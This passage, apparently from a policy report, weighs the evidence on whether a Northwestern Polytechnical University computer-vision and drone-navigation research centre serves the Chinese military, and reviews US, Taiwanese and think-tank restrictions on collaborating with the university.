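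CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) uses PLA procurement documents in the debate over China's access to American chips. In *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (September 2026), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, Seth Hosford argues that China's civilian drone research offers clues to its future military technology. One of his examples is batteries. A battery that stores more energy for the same weight lets a drone fly farther or carry more, whether the drone is civilian or military.

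The same reasoning could apply to OpenFlyV2, the 2026 navigation system developed partly by researchers with posts at NPU, because a drone that runs its own navigation model does not depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam. But Hosford's argument is about where a technology might end up. Showing that the PLA had adopted a particular civilian system would require evidence of a contract, a delivery or a user.

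### Links to OPTIMAL

Neither of the two NPU contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe is linked by name to OPTIMAL or iOPEN. The researchers give no department for the contracts, so any team in the university could have done the work. As examples of NPU's AI research, they name a national engineering centre for drone systems and a national laboratory for combining data from air, space, ground and sea. Neither appears in the award notices. Their absence, like OPTIMAL's, is weak evidence that they did no such work, because a laboratory inside a university would normally sign contracts in the university's name.

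The drone bodies in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's profile have their own names and are separate from the centre. However, Wang Qi connects OPTIMAL with the Unmanned System Research Institute. The biographical notes in Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper on GETNET, the program for finding changes between satellite images, list Wang Qi as a professor in NPU's School of Computer Science, in the Unmanned System Research Institute and in OPTIMAL. Wang Qi was also the first author of the centre's papers on scene classification and crowd counting.

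This link is real but limited. It shows that Wang held a post in 2019, two years after the institute opened, but Wang may no longer hold it. The note does not place Wang in the battlefield perception unit or mention any military project. The GETNET paper acknowledges funding from a national research programme, the National Natural Science Foundation, a fund for central universities and an optics laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

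Wang also has weaker links to the university's drone research through two co-authors. NPU's research portal lists Shen Junge with a National Key Laboratory of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Technology and Zhang Yuan with the Unmanned System Research Institute. The laboratory may be the one that NPU built with AVIC and the air force academy, but the university's drone bodies have such similar names that it is hard to be sure. The entries show that Wang wrote with people who had given those addresses at some point, but not what the joint papers were about or who paid for them. Li's much longer list of affiliations includes neither body.

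## Civilian science or defence research: the arguments and the evidence

The same record supports two different views of OPTIMAL. The first is that it is an ordinary academic group that happens to work at a defence university. Its researchers share their datasets and publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat or criticise them. They write papers with colleagues in Europe and North America, and the main grants the centre lists come from civilian bodies. The university's examples of uses for the research include medical diagnosis and driverless vehicles. An army that had found a decisive way to read aerial photographs would also be unlikely to want it published in a journal available to the US Air Force.

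On the other view, the researchers' intentions make little difference, because an army can use a published method without asking its inventor. Air forces need to know what an aerial picture shows, what has changed since the last one and how to get a drone to a target. NPU has built a drone laboratory with an aircraft maker and an air force academy, and it won more public AI contracts from the PLA than any of the other Seven Sons. Know-how moves easily in such a place, because a student who trains at the centre can later join a weapons project and bring skills that never appeared in a paper. Military-civil fusion is meant to encourage such moves.

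The second view has to rest on more than the methods, though. A laboratory in Munich that publishes a better way to find changes in satellite images also helps the PLA, whose engineers can read the paper. OPTIMAL is different only if military users are closer to it or get something from it that other readers don't.

### Whether the methods carry over to military use

Each of the main methods has a fairly obvious military use, but all would need more work before anyone could rely on them in the field.

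| Method | Nearest military task | What a fielded system would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the scene (ARCNet) | Sorting large numbers of aerial pictures by type of site | Recognition of particular aircraft and vehicles; training on military imagery, including radar images taken at night |
| Finding changes (GETNET) | Spotting new earthworks, buildings or camouflage | Much sharper images and fewer false alarms |
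| Counting people (programs tested on NWPU-Crowd) | Estimating numbers at a port, a camp or a protest | Reliable counts in near-empty scenes and of people under cover |
| Directing a drone in words (OpenFlyV2) | Reconnaissance or attack without a radio link | Flight at night and in smoke; recognition of moving targets; resistance to decoys |

ARCNet could classify a picture as showing an airport, but an analyst probably knows that already and needs to know which aircraft are parked there.

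Each pixel in GETNET's satellite images covers 900 square metres, while a tank covers about 40, less than 5 per cent of the pixel. Unmixing might still detect the tank, given a good sample of its paint, but a higher-resolution sensor would work better. GETNET also misclassified about 2 per cent of the pixels in the farmland scene. At that rate, an image of a million pixels would contain more than 20,000 errors, some of them missed changes and the rest false alarms that someone would have to check.

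Even the best crowd-counting program of 2020 counted people in empty pictures. Soldiers in the field also spread out and hide, so the police are a more likely customer than the army. Police use is civilian, but some foreign partners would object to it as strongly as to military use.

Drone navigation is the research closest to something an army could use. OpenFlyV2 already runs on the drone's own computer, which removes one of the usual obstacles to practical use, but it is still unreliable. The navigation work also has the weakest connection to the centre, because the Shanghai laboratory led it.

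The methods are therefore relevant to military tasks, but the published versions are far from being military systems. Tests on military imagery under field conditions would show how far. If a PLA tender or technical paper named one of the methods, that would show that the armed forces had adopted it, but not that the centre had helped them. The Georgetown researchers describe two NPU contracts, and neither title mentions any of the methods.

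### Funding and co-authors

The GETNET paper acknowledges no military funders. This is mild evidence for the open-science view, but it comes from one paper, and researchers acknowledge only the funding for work they publish, which normally excludes classified projects. Acknowledgements can therefore reveal military funding but can't rule it out. A fair test would be to check several hundred of the centre's papers for sponsors such as the Central Military Commission's science commission.

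The evidence from co-authorship is more mixed. Northwestern Polytechnical University's research portal has more than 200 co-author entries for Wang Qi, first author of the centre's main papers, including people at the Technical University of Munich, the German Aerospace Center, the University of Maryland and Alphabet, Google's parent company. This looks like an open academic network, though the ties may be weaker than the length of the list suggests. Five of the co-authors are at the University of Bari and six at Qatar University, and clusters like these probably come from one or two papers with very long author lists.

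Other addresses suggest links to defence. Two co-authors have worked at the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology in Xi'an, which the US government put on its Entity List in 1999 under rules on nuclear end uses, according to a 2004 edition of the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744*. Two more list a National Key Laboratory of Air-based Information Perception and Fusion, whose name suggests sensors carried on aircraft. Another lists Information Engineering University, the name of a PLA academy.

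These links are stronger evidence than the funding notes because they connect one of the centre's leading researchers with staff of institutes that do defence work. But the portal does not match addresses to papers. A joint paper could be about identifying missile sites or distinguishing wheat from maize, and a co-author may have moved to the institute afterwards. Wang also held posts outside OPTIMAL, so Wang's papers are not necessarily the centre's work.

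Besides the naval institute, Li's own entry includes a "Science and Technology on Electromechanical Dynamic Control Laboratory", a name that follows a common pattern in the English names of Chinese defence laboratories. Either address could belong to another author, because the list shows other signs of careless assembly. It gives TeleAI in three versions and includes a "Ministry Of Industry" that must be part of a longer name.

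The subject and co-authors of any paper with the naval address would help show whether its author is Li. If the paper is about image analysis and written with his usual co-authors, he probably had a real connection to a naval institute. If it is about ship engines and written with people he has never otherwise worked with, the author is probably someone else with the same name.

In November 2026, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, added a "Computer Vision and Image Processing Laboratory" to its list of NPU's major defence laboratories, according to the release notes in *The 2025 expansion*. The list is part of ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker, which covers more than 180 institutions. The laboratory's field is very close to OPTIMAL's, and a shared director or address would be the best evidence yet of a military tie, but the notes don't give the laboratory's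 director or address. It could just as well belong to NPU's School of Automation, which also does a lot of image research.

### "Vicinagearth security"

Li translates 临地安防 as "vicinagearth security", from "vicinage", an old word for neighbourhood. He is editor-in-chief of *Vicinagearth*, an open-access journal that covers the space from 1,000 metres below sea level to 10,000 metres above it. Its topics include drones, machine intelligence and photoelectric detection (sensing objects by the light they give off or reflect). NPU pays all the journal's publication charges, so it still supports Li's project although he has left for China Telecom.

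Submarines and military drones operate in this space, but so do fishing boats, delivery drones and airliners. The Chinese wording slightly favours a civilian reading, because 安防 is the ordinary term for the business of cameras, alarms and guards, whereas national defence is 国防. The products TeleAI showed in November 2026 fit this meaning, although border patrol, one of the uses it advertised, is close to military work.

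*China's Growing Low-Altitude Economy Boosts Military Readiness* (2025), a paper hosted on a US government website, supports a more suspicious interpretation. It argues that China's investment in civilian drones, low-flying aircraft and the systems that manage them could contribute significantly to the PLA's aims in a war. The same could be true of much that Li's journal covers. But the argument covers a whole sector of the economy and would apply equally to a company that delivers parcels by drone. Showing that vicinagearth security is a military programme would require evidence of a military sponsor or user, or a military mission in Li's own account of the idea.

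### What the restrictions on NPU cover

The US Commerce Department added NPU to the Entity List on 14 May 2001 for reasons related to missiles, thirteen years before the university opened OPTIMAL. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) required exporters to get a licence before sending NPU anything subject to US export rules, apart from two categories of less sensitive goods. Officials would consider each application separately and refuse it if the export would make a "material contribution" to the spread of missiles.

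On 20 September 2016 the US government extended the licence requirement to all items subject to the rules, including ordinary goods that appear on no control list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016), the government was moving some encryption products into the least controlled category and did not want twelve Chinese organisations, including NPU, to get them without a licence. The change had little to do with NPU's conduct. The missile-related test for licence applications stayed the same.

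Both texts regulate exports, and neither mentions joint papers. In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026) points out that US export rules exempt published basic research. Hu concludes that the Entity List cannot stop Americans from writing papers with people at listed universities. This seems right for the paper itself, but an American co-author who sent NPU a camera or unpublished software for the project could still need a licence.

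Research funding is now a bigger obstacle. On 8 July 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would no longer fund research in collaboration with organisations on several government lists, or with their employees. It planned to apply the policy in the fiscal year that began on 1 October. One of the lists is the Commerce Department's, which includes NPU. UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, advises its staff that the lists rest on different laws, but that research funders may use them to set extra conditions. This is a fair answer to Hu's complaint that NSF has stretched the lists beyond their purpose.

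The announcement did not make clear whether a joint paper counts as "research collaboration". The law firm Steptoe notes in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that NSF did not define the term, and it advises universities to treat joint publications as a possible breach. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), summarising a report in *Science*, quotes an official of the university association COGR as saying that co-authorship is not necessarily collaboration. The US National Institutes of Health, however, treats co-authorship as one sign of collaboration.

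An American in the position of GETNET's co-author at Mississippi State University could probably still write such a paper without an export licence, if the work used only public material. But the new policy would bar them from doing the research with NPU staff on an NSF grant.

Taiwan's measures are worded more broadly, but their force is less clear. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan bans exchanges with 7 Chinese universities over security concerns* (2025) reports that on 28 February 2025 the education minister, Cheng Ying-yao, said that Taiwanese universities may not hold exchanges with the Seven Sons. Cheng was concerned that China could steal key technologies. Hsueh and Brar's *Taiwan Blacklists 7 Military-Linked Chinese Universities, Restricting Exchanges* reports that the ministry also accused the seven of helping to develop weapons and taking part in Beijing's influence operations. According to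 ThePrint, an Indian news site, the ban covers "any academic activities or exchanges".

A joint paper could well be an "academic activity", but none of these reports mentions papers. The Taipei Times (2026) later used a weaker verb, writing that the ministry had "discouraged" exchanges with the Seven Sons but banned them with three other Chinese schools. The newspaper may have worded this loosely, or the ministry may enforce the two measures differently. The text of the ministry's instruction to universities would settle the question.

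In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 attributed an intrusion into NPU's computer networks to the US National Security Agency. If they were right, American intelligence thought the university worth spying on. NPU's aerospace work would be enough to explain that interest, so the intrusion is not evidence about OPTIMAL.

### Rating a university or judging a project

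ASPI rates most institutions in its tracker as low, medium, high or very high risk, based on the chance that a foreign partner's work will end up serving the Chinese military or security services. Its *Help & Support* page lists the main factors: supervision by the ministry in charge of the defence industry, defence laboratories and research topics, partnerships with arms companies, and any past involvement in espionage or export violations. Northwestern Polytechnical University is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and shares a drone laboratory with the air force, so it is very unlikely to be rated low risk.

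Nearly all of those factors describe the university as a whole, and applying them to OPTIMAL's work can give inconsistent results. ASPI added a page on XIOPM, the Academy's institute in Xi'an, in September 2026, but it does not rate the Academy or its institutes. The 2019 GETNET paper lists Wang at NPU and Li at XIOPM. A foreign university that relied on the ratings would therefore be warned about Wang but not about Li, although they wrote the paper together.

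ASPI does not recommend using the ratings so mechanically. It describes the tracker as "not a tool for profiling individuals or supporting wholesale restrictions", and says a small college planning a summer language course has less to worry about than a large research university. The US State Department helped pay for the tracker's first version in 2019, which is a reason to look carefully at how ASPI chose its factors, but ASPI's advice is moderate.

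American policy has gone further. NSF used to approve such collaborations case by case, but its new rule bans them, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. In the same month, the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading civilian universities, to its own research blacklist, as Frontado (2026) reports in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*. As such a list grows, inclusion on it becomes weaker evidence of any one university's military ties.

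In August the Pentagon gave 30 American universities two weeks to review their foreign partnerships and end any problematic ones, or risk losing funding. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence (*Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, 2026). By late October, 30 colleges had reported more than 80 actions connected with ending partnerships (The Star, *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push*, 2026).

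Critics say that this does science considerable harm and adds little security. Hu cites a 2025 report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, which found that joint US-Chinese papers fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024 while China's scientific standing kept rising. That is a reasonable objection to holding back Chinese science in general, but a weaker one to a policy aimed at particular military technologies, because a country's overall research output could grow even if its missile programme had lost a useful partner.

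The better argument for judging each project separately is that NPU is large, and most of the evidence against it concerns people a given partner will never meet. A joint study of how people cooperate, which is one of the centre's subjects, has little in common with work on hypersonic vehicles. The argument for judging the university as a whole is that outsiders see only the part of a project NPU shows them, and have no say in who uses the results next or where the students go.

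The case for caution depends largely on what the partners exchange. If a project uses Google Earth images and ends in a paper with public code, a reviewer can see almost everything NPU would gain from it. It is much harder to trace what the university gains from unpublished software, access to a new sensor or a two-year visit by a doctoral student, so its military links are a sensible reason for caution in those cases. Someone could find out how often NSF's reviewers were wrong by tracing where the results and people ended up from the projects it approved case by case over the years.
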